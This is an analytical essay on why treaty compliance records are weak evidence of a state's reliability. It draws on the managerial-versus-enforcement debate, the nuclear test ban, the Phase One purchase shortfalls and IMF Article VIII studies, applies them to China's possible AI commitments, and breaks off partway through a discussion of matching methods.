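# Pitfalls in judging a state's reliability from its treaty compliance record, with China's AI pledges as the case

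## How a treaty record is used to judge a state

A state's compliance record lists the occasions when it kept or broke its international commitments, and observers' verdict on each. Governments look at such records before they sign anything new, much as a lender looks at a credit history, and political scientists have argued for decades about what the records are worth. The question is now pressing because in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence and, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Anyone following the talks will want to know whether China would keep a more demanding agreement that resulted from them, and the obvious evidence is what it did with its earlier promises.

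The current arrangement contains little that either side could break. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it with voluntary, non-binding measures and notes that it has no means of verification or enforcement. The harder question is whether the two sides could rely on a successor that required each to give up something it wants. In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, argues that nobody could check whether China honoured an AI commitment: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

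These two positions are closer than they look. A state's character matters little when the other side can detect and punish violations, but it is nearly all the other side has to go on when violations can't be detected. A state's record therefore matters most for the commitments that are hardest to verify, which are also the ones whose past violations were hardest to find.

### The inference in three steps

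The argument from record to forecast usually comes compressed into one line, something like "they cheated before, so they'll cheat again". Written out, it has three steps:

1. The state kept (or broke) its past commitments.
2. This conduct reveals a lasting disposition to keep (or break) its word.
3. That disposition will govern its conduct under an AI agreement.

Sceptics who call China's arms control record poor and optimists who list the treaties it has kept use the same argument with a different first step. A fault in the second or third step therefore weakens both cases equally.

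The second step works only if the conduct came from something in the state and not from its circumstances, which many political scientists doubt. According to Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, the dominant view in international relations is that an agreement no third party can enforce must be "self-enforcing", meaning that each party keeps to it for as long as it gains more from continuing than from walking away. If that were the whole explanation, an observer could learn from twenty years of compliance what the payoffs were in that period, but nothing about the state's character.

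The same body of theory contains a partial reply. Some governments take on serious difficulties to enter an agreement, such as a hard fight at home over ratification. A government that meant to cheat would have no reason to do this, so doing it is evidence that the government intends to comply. This supports the second step for commitments that are hard to make, but not for easy ones, and a leader's statement at a summit is among the easiest.

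The third step requires a state's disposition to comply in one field, such as trade or nuclear testing, to carry over to AI. Simmons cites work suggesting that governments cultivate several reputations at once, and that a reputation may do little to support agreements in an unrelated field or where others can't easily observe conduct. Both limits seem to apply to an AI agreement.

### Compliance, treaty effect and reliability

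People use "keeping a treaty" loosely for three things, and they need separate names.

Compliance is conduct that matches what a commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. The definition goes back to the political scientist Oran Young, who wrote that compliance occurs "when the actual behavior of a given subject conforms to prescribed behavior" (quoted in Simmons 1998, *Compliance with International Agreements*). A state that promised to cut a pollutant by 30 percent and did nothing about it would still comply if a recession shut half its factories and emissions fell by 35 percent.

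Treaty effect is the change in conduct that the commitment causes. Suppose a neighbour made the same promise, passed strict rules and cut emissions by 20 percent, when it would have cut them by 5 percent without the treaty. The neighbour missed its target and is in breach, but the treaty reduced its emissions by an extra 15 percentage points, compared with zero for the state with the recession. A compliance table would rank these two states in the wrong order for anyone who wanted to know which took its promise seriously.

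(Two more terms sit close by. The neighbour's strict rules are what Simmons calls implementation, the domestic measures meant to bring compliance about. Effectiveness is whether the agreement did anything about the underlying problem, and she points out that a badly designed agreement can have high compliance and hardly touch pollution levels.)

Reliability is the probability that a state will keep a given commitment when it would benefit from breaking it. The Vienna Document, under which participating states share information about their armed forces to build confidence, offers a fairly close example of why past compliance may not show this. According to War on the Rocks, Russia announced in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would stop sharing. Any information it provided in earlier years was provided when it had little to lose by doing so. An observer in 2015 who used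 that record to predict how Russia would behave in a major war would have been relying on the wrong evidence, even if the record was accurate.

A state can have a high compliance rate and still be unreliable. Suppose a state has twenty commitments and a motive to break only two of them. If it breaks those two and keeps the other eighteen, its compliance rate is 90 percent, even though it broke every commitment it had a motive to break.

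Most people who ask about China and AI are asking about reliability. The records they consult list compliance.

### Treaties, political statements and company pledges

Writers on China cite all of these as part of its "record", though the promises differ in who made them and in the consequences of breaking them.

A treaty is a formal agreement between sovereign states. It creates legal obligations only for the states that ratify it, and a clause with "must" binds them more strongly than one with "should". Scholars often assert that breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation more than dropping a political commitment does. Simmons argues that this claim needs evidence and finds some in survey experiments by Michael Tomz, where people were much more likely to oppose a policy once they learned that it violated international law, though she warns against reading too much into surveys.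 If the claim holds, a broken treaty is stronger evidence that a state is unreliable than a broken political commitment, and a record that counts them alike leaves out that difference.

Political statements by leaders need no ratification and sometimes have no text. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. An analyst who enters "China promised human control of military AI" in a table is relying on an American official's account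 of a conversation.

Observers still score such statements. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. This suggests that pledges are more likely to end up in a record when reporters can count what was delivered, as they can with soybeans.

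Company conduct is the least relevant evidence of whether a state keeps its treaties. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. This figure describes the conduct of firms, not the state, and it shows that firms broke a promise only if the other five had promised to publish.

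Accusations against companies can quickly become accusations against their state. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 the FBI and the NSA alleged that AI labs in China had been systematically harvesting data from their American rivals, and that Beijing probably knew about it. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that this was normal practice in the industry. Nine days later, an Associated Press story said the United States had accused "China" of the extraction, leaving out both the labs and the word "probably". The episode counts as non-compliance by China only if someone can identify a commitment the Chinese state made and show that the state broke it. Whether knowing about a company's conduct is enough to break a commitment depends on what the state had promised.

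China's domestic AI law can also be mistaken for evidence of treaty compliance. Some of it binds companies, but some, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, is guidance, as a Chinese technology analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Strict domestic rules may show that Beijing worries about the same dangers as Washington, but they are not promises to Washington, and enforcing them is not compliance with an international agreement.

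### Why compliance is hard to identify at all

Even with a real treaty and a real state, the first step of the inference is weaker than it looks, as Simmons explains in a 1998 review.

A compliance rate needs a denominator, and it is far from clear what that would be. A state that signed a ban on nuclear tests could be counted as complying once, or once for every day on which it doesn't test. Researchers looking at the same conduct have disagreed vehemently over whether most foreign policy follows the rules, and it is hard to see how counting could settle the disagreement.

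Even a single case of apparent noncompliance can be hard to judge. Negotiators often write agreements to permit a range of interpretations. Young's definition of a violation requires conduct to depart "significantly" from the rule, so someone must decide what is significant. States can be deliberately ambiguous or slow, often where verification is already difficult. Others try in good faith and fall short. Simmons describes a comparison of nine countries across five environmental accords, which concluded that administrative capacity (trained staff, money, legal authority and access to information) was a crucial variable. A compliance record can look the same whether a state was unable or unwilling to comply, but only unwillingness is evidence of bad faith.

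In 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, the meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. Based on the dates alone, someone compiling a treaty record could count the twenty-month gap as either a broken commitment or a diplomatic protest that left the agreement intact.

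Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying compliance with rulings. When a World Trade Organization panel tells a government to change a specific policy, an outsider can check fairly well whether it did, and can calculate a compliance rate. But governments willing to make concessions are more likely to submit to a third party, so the sample makes governments look more compliant than they are. Trade cases have a different skew, toward the largest traders, because complainants gain more from suing them than from suing small ones.

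Another approach is to judge a state's conduct by the parties' prevailing expectations, or by how the state justified it and whether other states accepted the justification. This is sensible among friendly states, but between rivals it leaves the judgment to those with the strongest motive to reach a particular conclusion.

The new incident channel would face all of these problems. Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. If a Chinese lab lost control of a model for a day and Beijing did not report it, American officials could call that a violation and Chinese officials could deny that any duty existed. The published terms would not settle the dispute.

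### The chain from conduct to record

Between what a state does and what an analyst eventually says about it lie seven links, and each can fail in its own way.

- Choice of commitment: governments tend to promise what they already meant to do, so a high compliance rate may reflect only how little the promises demanded.
- Joining: if the states that sign are the ones already inclined to comply, an observer can mistake their inclination for the treaty's work.
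- Detection: outsiders find some kinds of violation far more easily than others, so the known violations are a skewed sample of the real ones.
- Verdict: vague wording and unclear motives let two honest observers file the same conduct under opposite headings.
- Citation: an advocate who quotes three cases out of fifty commitments can make almost any state look either faithful or treacherous.
- Comparison: two states with different commitments, under different degrees of scrutiny, will have different numbers of known breaches even if they are equally reliable.
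- Forecast: an accurate record from one field, gathered under one set of incentives, may be weak evidence about another field where the incentives are much stronger.

Promises that are easy to keep and violations that go undetected make a state look more reliable than it is, while cases chosen by a hostile critic make it look less reliable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

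## Why easy commitments produce high compliance

Governments write their own treaty commitments and can't be bound without their consent. Diplomats also rarely spend years negotiating terms they expect someone to break. A compliance rate therefore depends partly on how well a state behaves and partly on how much it agreed to do, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Political scientists debated this in the 1990s, in an argument nominally about whether treaties need enforcement.

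### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, ask why states keep treaties when no world police can force them to. Part of their answer is that rethinking a policy takes time and staff, so a bureaucracy with a rule tends to follow it, and an official who wants to break the rule has to persuade everyone else. Another part is that treaties already suit the states that sign them, since each government has usually argued over the text for years, first among its own departments and then with the other parties. The rest is that states feel obliged to keep their treaties. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have answered with some limited countermeasure, whereas the same system built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have put cooperation of every kind at risk.

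If they are right, most lapses have innocent explanations: the text was unclear, the government lacked the staff and money to carry it out, or economic and social change overtook the timetable. Better dispute procedures and technical help would fix most of this. Openness about each party's conduct would deter the occasional state tempted to cheat, since a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less. Punishment would be costly, hard to target and mostly irrelevant. Other scholars, including Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, held similar views, and critics called the group the managerial school because it treated non-compliance as a problem to manage.

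The Chayeses adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties, because it helps people design better ones. They don't claim to know how good compliance actually is. They quote the lawyer Louis Henkin's famous line that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" and remark that nobody seems to have supplied any evidence for it. Compliance is also hard to measure, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The assumption is reasonable for a treaty drafter, but it is not evidence about any particular state.

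### The orchestra's repertoire

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties, and with little enforcement, but argue that we can infer little from this. They use a story about school orchestras to explain why.

An orchestra that has little time to rehearse and doesn't want to embarrass itself will choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Suppose a school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where cuts to the music budget have left orchestras with 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both. She can't conclude from this that rehearsals are a waste of money, because she hasn't checked what the orchestras played.

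States also choose which treaties to join. The Chayeses observe that no state need enter a treaty that doesn't suit it, and that where violations are widespread, the original bargain was probably a bad one. They take this self-selection as a reason to expect compliance, while Downs and colleagues take it as a reason to distrust the compliance rate. Both inferences seem sound, since self-selection explains why the rate is high and also makes it a poor guide to how states would behave under harder terms.

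Judging a compliance record requires a measure of how difficult the commitments were. Downs and colleagues propose depth, meaning how far a commitment requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it. A shallow commitment requires little or no departure, so states can comply perfectly with a treaty that fails completely. The Chayeses mention in a footnote that members of the International Whaling Commission kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

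### Why deeper treaties need heavier punishment

The theoretical half of the argument is a model of two states that tax each other's goods. They face a prisoners' dilemma, because both do better if both cut tariffs than if neither does, but each does best by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. Each starts with a 100 percent tariff, and a treaty would have both cut by the same amount.

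A government has little temptation to cheat on a small tariff cut. At the start, each government has set its tariff at the level it likes best, given what the other charges. Small moves away from that level hardly matter, so a government that goes from 100 to 99 loses almost nothing and would gain almost nothing by cheating. Each further point hurts it more than the one before. But its exporters gain from the first point of the other government's cut.

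The formula for each state's payoff in the paper's appendix implies that if both sides cut by *x*, the gain from cheating for one period grows with *x*², while the benefit of the treaty is roughly proportional to *x* when *x* is small. Doubling a small cut therefore roughly doubles what the treaty is worth to each side but quadruples what a cheat could gain.

The only thing holding the treaty together is the threat that the injured state will put its own tariff back up for a while. During that time the cheat loses the benefit of the treaty. States also care less about later losses than about immediate gains, which the model expresses with a discount factor of 0.95: a benefit one period from now counts for 95 percent of the same benefit today (an interest rate of about 5 percent). A threat of *n* periods of punishment is enough if

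gain from cheating once ≤ benefit per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for punishment that never ends. So even the harshest punishment available takes away only 19 periods' worth of benefit.

With the payoffs Downs and colleagues chose, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment to hold. Even endless punishment can sustain a cut of no more than 37.19 percent, so a 40 percent cut fails in the model. The exact figures depend on the payoffs and shouldn't be applied to a real treaty. The general pattern should still apply, with deeper cuts requiring a greater threat of punishment until no threat is enough.

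If states in such a world can manage only mild retaliation, they will know this, so they will sign 5 percent treaties and keep them. An observer of a hundred such treaties will find nearly perfect compliance and no punishment, but will have learned nothing about what the same governments would do under a 30 percent treaty. The observer can't learn this from the absence of punishment either. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) points out that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so punishment can be rare both where enforcement is irrelevant and where it is the whole reason states comply.

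### Freezes and cuts in arms control

If the model is roughly right, deep agreements without enforcement should be scarce. Downs and colleagues look for them among the arms control agreements the United States had made since 1945. Many of these never tempted anyone to cheat. The "hot line" between Washington and Moscow is one, and the new AI incident channel looks similar in this respect.

The big nuclear agreements of the 1970s were less demanding than they sound. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I, 1972) froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. Both could add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had. SALT II did require real reductions in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based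 missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent between signing and 1985. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles it allowed on each bomber, could grow by 50 to 70 percent. Either side could have complied fully with SALT II during a large build-up. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted that its limits closely matched what both already planned to build.

The agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder for the theory to explain. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, another sharply reduced conventional forces there, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. None had much enforcement. Downs and colleagues are inclined to count these as deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but they give a reason to hesitate. Measuring START's depth requires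 estimating what the Soviet Union would have done without it, which is difficult because the Soviet Union dissolved. Using Soviet conduct in the 1980s for that estimate, they suggest, would be like crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

This doubt is fair, but it is also convenient for people whose theory START seems to contradict. It applies to the American cuts too, because the United States had built its arsenal against an adversary that was falling apart.

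Trade gives firmer support to the theory that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the panel's report, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much lower barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also removed the veto and made retaliation close to automatic. The managerial account, which attributes lapses to causes such as unclear rules, also fits the old system poorly. European wheat flour subsidies broke the trade rules, and hardly anyone, including the governments responsible, blamed confusion about what the rules meant.

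The oil tanker case is the most instructive because both schools claim it as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists, including Mitchell, who studied the case, credit transparency, because an inspector can see a tank but not a discharge at night. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and enforcement changed together, so the case can't show which mattered more. It does show that compliance can rise when the demands get heavier, so a poor record under a mild rule doesn't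 prove that a stricter one would fail.

### How to measure depth, and how the measure fails

A commitment's depth depends on what the state would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from either the state's behavior when it signed or the trend in its behavior over the preceding years, though they call both estimates crude.

Measuring a promise against a country's conduct at signing can give a completely different result from measuring it against the country's trend. Suppose a country's emissions stand at 100 and rise by 5 a year, and it promises to freeze them for ten years. The promise requires no cut from the starting level, but by the tenth year it requires emissions to be 50 below the trend. A neighbour whose emissions are falling by 5 a year promises to get from 100 to 50 over the same decade. That is a cut of 50 from the starting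 level but no cut from the trend. An analyst who uses the same measure for both countries will badly misjudge one of them.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals may have been an easy commitment. Downs and colleagues report that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and quote economists who thought the protocol mainly recorded reductions that polluters were ready to make anyway. If so, its excellent compliance record is weak evidence of how the same governments would treat a promise that was hard to keep.

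Wars, recessions and changes of government can also break a trend, which makes the years before signing a bad guide to the years after. START is the extreme example. Some commitments also have no quantity to measure, as Downs concedes about hotlines.

The best-known attempt to test the theory with numbers is in Downs's 1998 article. He and two colleagues scored fifty environmental agreements, all in force and signed by the United States, for depth and enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify with confidence, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. Across the fifty, the correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, which is strong for data of this kind.

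The correlation between depth and enforcement is weaker support for the theory than it sounds. The team measured depth by how much states' conduct changed between signing and the latest published reports, rather than by how much change the treaty required. If strong enforcement makes states do more of what they promised, strongly enforced treaties would score as deeper even if the original demands had been identical. That would still suggest that enforcement matters, but not that states attach it to harder promises, which is the theory's claim. The measure also counts changes that states would have made without the treaty. Downs himself recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the data.

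### What the managerial school gets right

A shallow agreement can still be worth having. The Chayeses argue that when strict terms would drive away essential parties, a looser text may be the start of more serious attention to the problem. They cite the many treaties that let members tighten technical rules later without a new ratification. However, Downs examined twenty-one environmental agreements and doubted that regimes reliably deepen in this way.

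Downs and colleagues acknowledge that deep cooperation with little enforcement also exists. They think new technology, shifting prices, changes of government and new ideas have probably done more for compliance than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined, but they object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose.

Downs argues that ambiguity in a treaty may be deliberate, because negotiators who can't agree sometimes choose vague words so that they can announce a deal. Weak capacity can also be a choice, since a government decides how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. An analyst who excuses every lapse that involved unclear wording or too few inspectors will therefore excuse some deliberate ones.

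The compliance rate is still not good evidence of reliability. A hotline might prevent a war, but a government's record of answering it for twenty years would not show whether that government would give up a weapon it wanted. A low rate also does not prove that a commitment had no effect. According to Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, some of the most effective international institutions have very low formal compliance.

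So a compliance record needs to show at least whether the state kept each commitment and how demanding that commitment was. Two of China's commitments show what that second judgment involves.

### China and the nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Once the treaty enters into force, each party agrees not to carry out nuclear explosions, to prevent them on its territory and not to help anyone else carry one out (Matsick 2020, *Shaking the Rust Off the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Ratification Process*). China had attacked the treaty for years before signing it, as it had the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

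China's promise to stop nuclear testing was arguably deep. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a Stanford paper, compares how mature each nuclear state's programme was and how well each had prepared to stop testing, and concludes that a ban would constrain China more than the others. China was also giving up testing after running far fewer tests than the United States or the Soviet Union had. It carried out 45 confirmed tests, according to RNA Media, out of a worldwide total that Matsick puts at more than 2,000.

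A state gives up less by promising to stop nuclear testing when it has just finished the tests it needed. China conducted its last declared test on 29 July 1996, less than two months before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. RNA Media describes a widespread view that the test validated newer warhead designs for smaller, mobile missiles.

The two yardsticks for depth give different results here. China conducted 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate, it has forgone about forty tests in the three decades since. If the July 1996 test completed the programme, the true number could be close to zero. It is most likely somewhere in between, but the testing record isn't enough to determine where.

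The promise also has limited legal force. China has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it, and Chinese experts told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that their government was waiting for the United States to ratify first. A table entry reading "test ban: complied" would therefore describe restraint under a treaty that is not yet in force.

China's restraint under the test ban, which nobody can legally compel, is on balance modest evidence of its reliability, and better evidence than any number of commitments to hold talks. Reciprocity could also explain the restraint, because other nuclear states might resume testing if China did, and China might prefer that nobody tests. But this explanation is weaker if the ban constrains China most, as the Stanford conclusion holds. China would then have the most ground to make up through a general return to testing, so the threat of one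 should worry Beijing less than it worries others.

### The Phase One purchases

In the Phase One trade deal, signed with the first Trump administration in January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. Few international promises are so large or so easy to count, and China missed this one. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, puts purchases at $288.8 billion, 57 percent of the $502.4 billion target.

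That percentage overstates how much of its promise China kept, because most of the target was trade that already existed. The agreement called for an extra $200 billion on top of the $302.4 billion that China would have bought by continuing at its 2017 rate. China would therefore have met 60 percent of the target without changing anything. It ended $13.6 billion below the 2017 baseline, so it delivered none of the extra $200 billion.

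The totals hide large differences between sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) gives the extra purchases China promised in each, and Bown gives the results.

| Sector | Extra purchases promised (Congressional Research Service) | Share of full target met (Bown) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | $32 billion | 83% | Sales returned to 2017 levels |
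| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% | Cars reached 39% of target, aircraft 18% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% | Travel fell 90% in 2020 |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% | Sales in 2021 were more than double their level before the trade war |

Energy has the worst score and the largest growth. Agriculture has the best score, though soybeans, the biggest farm export, only got back to where they had been before the trade war. Anyone ranking the four sectors by compliance would put the one where Chinese buying changed most at the bottom. (Whether the deal caused the growth in energy sales is a separate matter, and Bown doesn't claim that it did.)

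The pandemic wrecked the services target because tourists and business travellers couldn't fly, but it explains much less of the shortfall in goods. China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose 31 percent in 2021, and much of what it bought came from other countries. The Congressional Research Service names the pandemic as one cause of the shortfall and China's efforts to diversify its farm and energy suppliers as another. Diversifying was a policy, and it worked against China's promise to buy more from one supplier.

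Some of the shortfall had causes in the United States. American energy companies warned the administration in January 2020 that they lacked the capacity to supply what China was promising to buy. Carmakers had moved production for the Chinese market out of the United States after the 2018 tariffs. Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes. Bown calls the targets unrealistic from the start and sees "some degree of bad faith on both sides" in signing them.

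Trivial and impossible targets are both poor tests of reliability, because reliable and unreliable states get the same result on them. The Phase One commitments worth studying are the ones China could have met with some sacrifice, and aircraft may be the best example. The agreement gave credit for orders as well as deliveries, and China could place orders without open borders or finished planes. By the end of 2021 nobody had announced any additional orders, and the Biden administration was complaining that Chinese policy was holding back sales. China did have safety grounds for refusing the 737 MAX until its regulators set out terms for the plane's return in December 2021, so the aircraft record isn't clean evidence, but it is still better evidence than the 57 percent figure.

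Both governments have judged China's compliance anyway. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a notice from the US Trade Representative, refers to China's "apparent failure to comply". It uses somewhat larger totals than Bown, with more than $535 billion promised and a shortfall of more than $217 billion. According to GMT8 Press (2026), Beijing replied that China diligently fulfilled its obligations despite the pandemic and the disruption that followed.

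Phase One also fits the pattern that Downs and colleagues describe, in which a deep promise with weak enforcement doesn't hold. If 90 days of talks failed to settle a dispute, either side could take proportionate action, which the agreement didn't specify. Washington opened its formal investigation in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase deadline. Most of the American tariffs stayed in place throughout, so China had less to lose by falling short than if the deal had removed them. But China might well have missed such unrealistic targets even under strict enforcement, so the case only weakly supports the theory.

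The same agreement contained shallow promises, some of which were very easy to keep. According to the Congressional Research Service, China agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express to operate in the country, but not to approve them. It could therefore keep that promise even if it rejected every application.

China also promised not to force foreign companies to hand over their technology, a practice it had always denied. The promise required no change if the denials were true, but it was one of the deepest commitments in the agreement if the American accusations were true. To judge how much weight the promise deserves in China's record, one must first decide which government was right about China's conduct before 2020.

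## Whether treaties change behaviour or attract states that would comply anyway

Even a demanding commitment changes nothing if the only states that accept it had already decided to comply, which is called screening. Under constraint, the commitment holds a state to conduct it would otherwise have abandoned. Screening and constraint both produce a good compliance record, and a long dispute over an obscure rule about foreign currency shows how hard it is to tell them apart.

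### Article VIII and the case for constraint

Importers usually need foreign currency to pay foreign suppliers, and governments that run short of it are tempted to ration it. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty forbids this for "current" payments, which include those for goods, services and interest. A country can belong to the Fund for decades without accepting Article VIII, because new members may keep their existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement. Acceptance is voluntary, but a government can't withdraw it.

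The rule is unusually well suited to research because the Fund offers no direct reward for accepting it and rarely punishes members for breaking it, so rewards and penalties do little to distort the comparison. The Fund also publishes data on each member's policies, so outsiders can see which members are restricting payments.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the commitment changes what governments do. In her account, a government signs to convince traders and investors that it won't bring back restrictions on payments. If it breaks its word, they take their business to a competitor with a better reputation, and the risk of that loss gives it a reason to comply. She compared signatories with non-signatories, allowing for differences in their economic conditions, and found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

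### Good conduct before the signature

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argues that this comparison is biased because countries choose whether to sign. She likens it to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, the drug looks worse than it is. With Article VIII, the bias should run the other way and make the treaty look more effective than it is, because the Fund usually urges a country to sign only after the country has removed most or all of its restrictions.

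Her data cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26 percent. Non-signatories did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent. The dispute is about how much of that 50-point gap the commitment caused.

Most of the improvement seems to have come too early for the signature to explain it. Among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in about the four years before signing. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein found no statistically significant difference between their conduct in those years and that of countries that had already signed. Future signatories also restricted less than countries that never signed, even long before joining.

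Von Stein doubts that these governments removed restrictions because they were planning to sign and wanted to start with a good reputation. Countries behaved best in the year they signed and then slipped somewhat, which would be odd if they had just spent four years building a reputation. The Fund pressed countries to remove restrictions first and generally didn't stress the legal commitment until they had.

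Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, take the opposite view. They would count the early improvement as part of the treaty's effect, because a government that intends to sign has good reason to find out first whether it can comply. The decline from 70 to 31 percent can't settle this, since both accounts predict it. It would help to know why particular governments lifted their restrictions when they did.

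### How to look for causes nobody measured

Researchers can compare signatories and non-signatories that have the same growth rate, reserves and other measured characteristics. But these countries may still differ in something nobody measured, such as how strongly their leaders believe in open markets. If leaders with a stronger belief in open markets sign more often and impose fewer restrictions, researchers will attribute the effect of that belief to the treaty.

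Von Stein looks for signs of these hidden causes in her prediction errors. She uses one equation to predict which countries sign, a second to predict which signatories restrict payments, and a third to predict which non-signatories do. Some countries sign even though their measured circumstances suggest they wouldn't. If those countries also restrict payments less than predicted, something unmeasured probably explains both.

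She found this pattern among signatories, where the correlation between the two kinds of error was −0.53 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and very unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation among non-signatories was −0.34, which could be due to chance.

Including the hidden causes in the model let her estimate the effect of an average non-signatory signing with nothing else about it changed. Signing would make the state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments again in the first year after lifting its restrictions. From the second year on, it would make almost no difference, whereas the standard method put the second-year effect at 23 points. She concluded that the commitment itself has little effect once the reasons for joining are accounted for.

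### The reply from Simmons and Hopkins

Simmons and Hopkins reply, partly on theoretical grounds, that they think evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. If signing is burdensome and governments dislike breaking their word, mostly governments that expect to comply will sign, so a treaty that constrains its members will also screen out many governments that do not expect to comply. A government may sign in good faith and five years later face a currency crisis it did not foresee. It will then try harder than a non-signatory to avoid restrictions, because it has staked its reputation on avoiding them.

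This seems right, and it means that treaties both screen states and constrain them, so the useful question is how much they do of each.

In the rest of their reply, Simmons and Hopkins criticise von Stein's statistics. Her method has to assume that the hidden causes follow a particular bell-shaped pattern, which nobody can check. Her equation for signing also includes a marker for the years after a country signs. Only signatories have such years, so the marker predicts signing perfectly, which leaves the usual calculation with no valid answer. Simmons and Hopkins found 1,232 observations for which her model put the probability of signing above 0.999999.

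They then reran her model without allowing for hidden causes. If hidden causes explained why her estimate was so much lower than the original, the effect should have risen towards 27 points. It rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 12.9 to 16.4 points in the second. Most of the difference between the two studies came from other technical choices, above all how each allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

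That result undermines the claim that selection accounts for most of the original finding, but it also makes the original finding look fragile. When Simmons and Hopkins handled time in the 2000 model the way von Stein does, the estimated effect in the second year was about 12 percentage points. They point out that this is still a large effect, because a year after its last restriction, a non-signatory had a 24 percent chance of going back to restrictions, compared with 11 percent for a signatory.

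### What matching found

Simmons and Hopkins instead preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a very similar country that didn't sign. They sought matches for 66 signatories with data from four years before signing to one year after, drawing on 1,634 six-year periods from countries that were not signing at the time. They required each pair to have the same average level of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated likelihood of signing. They also tried to measure the "political will" that von Stein had treated as hidden, using signs such as whether a country let capital move freely and whether it belonged to the world trade regime.

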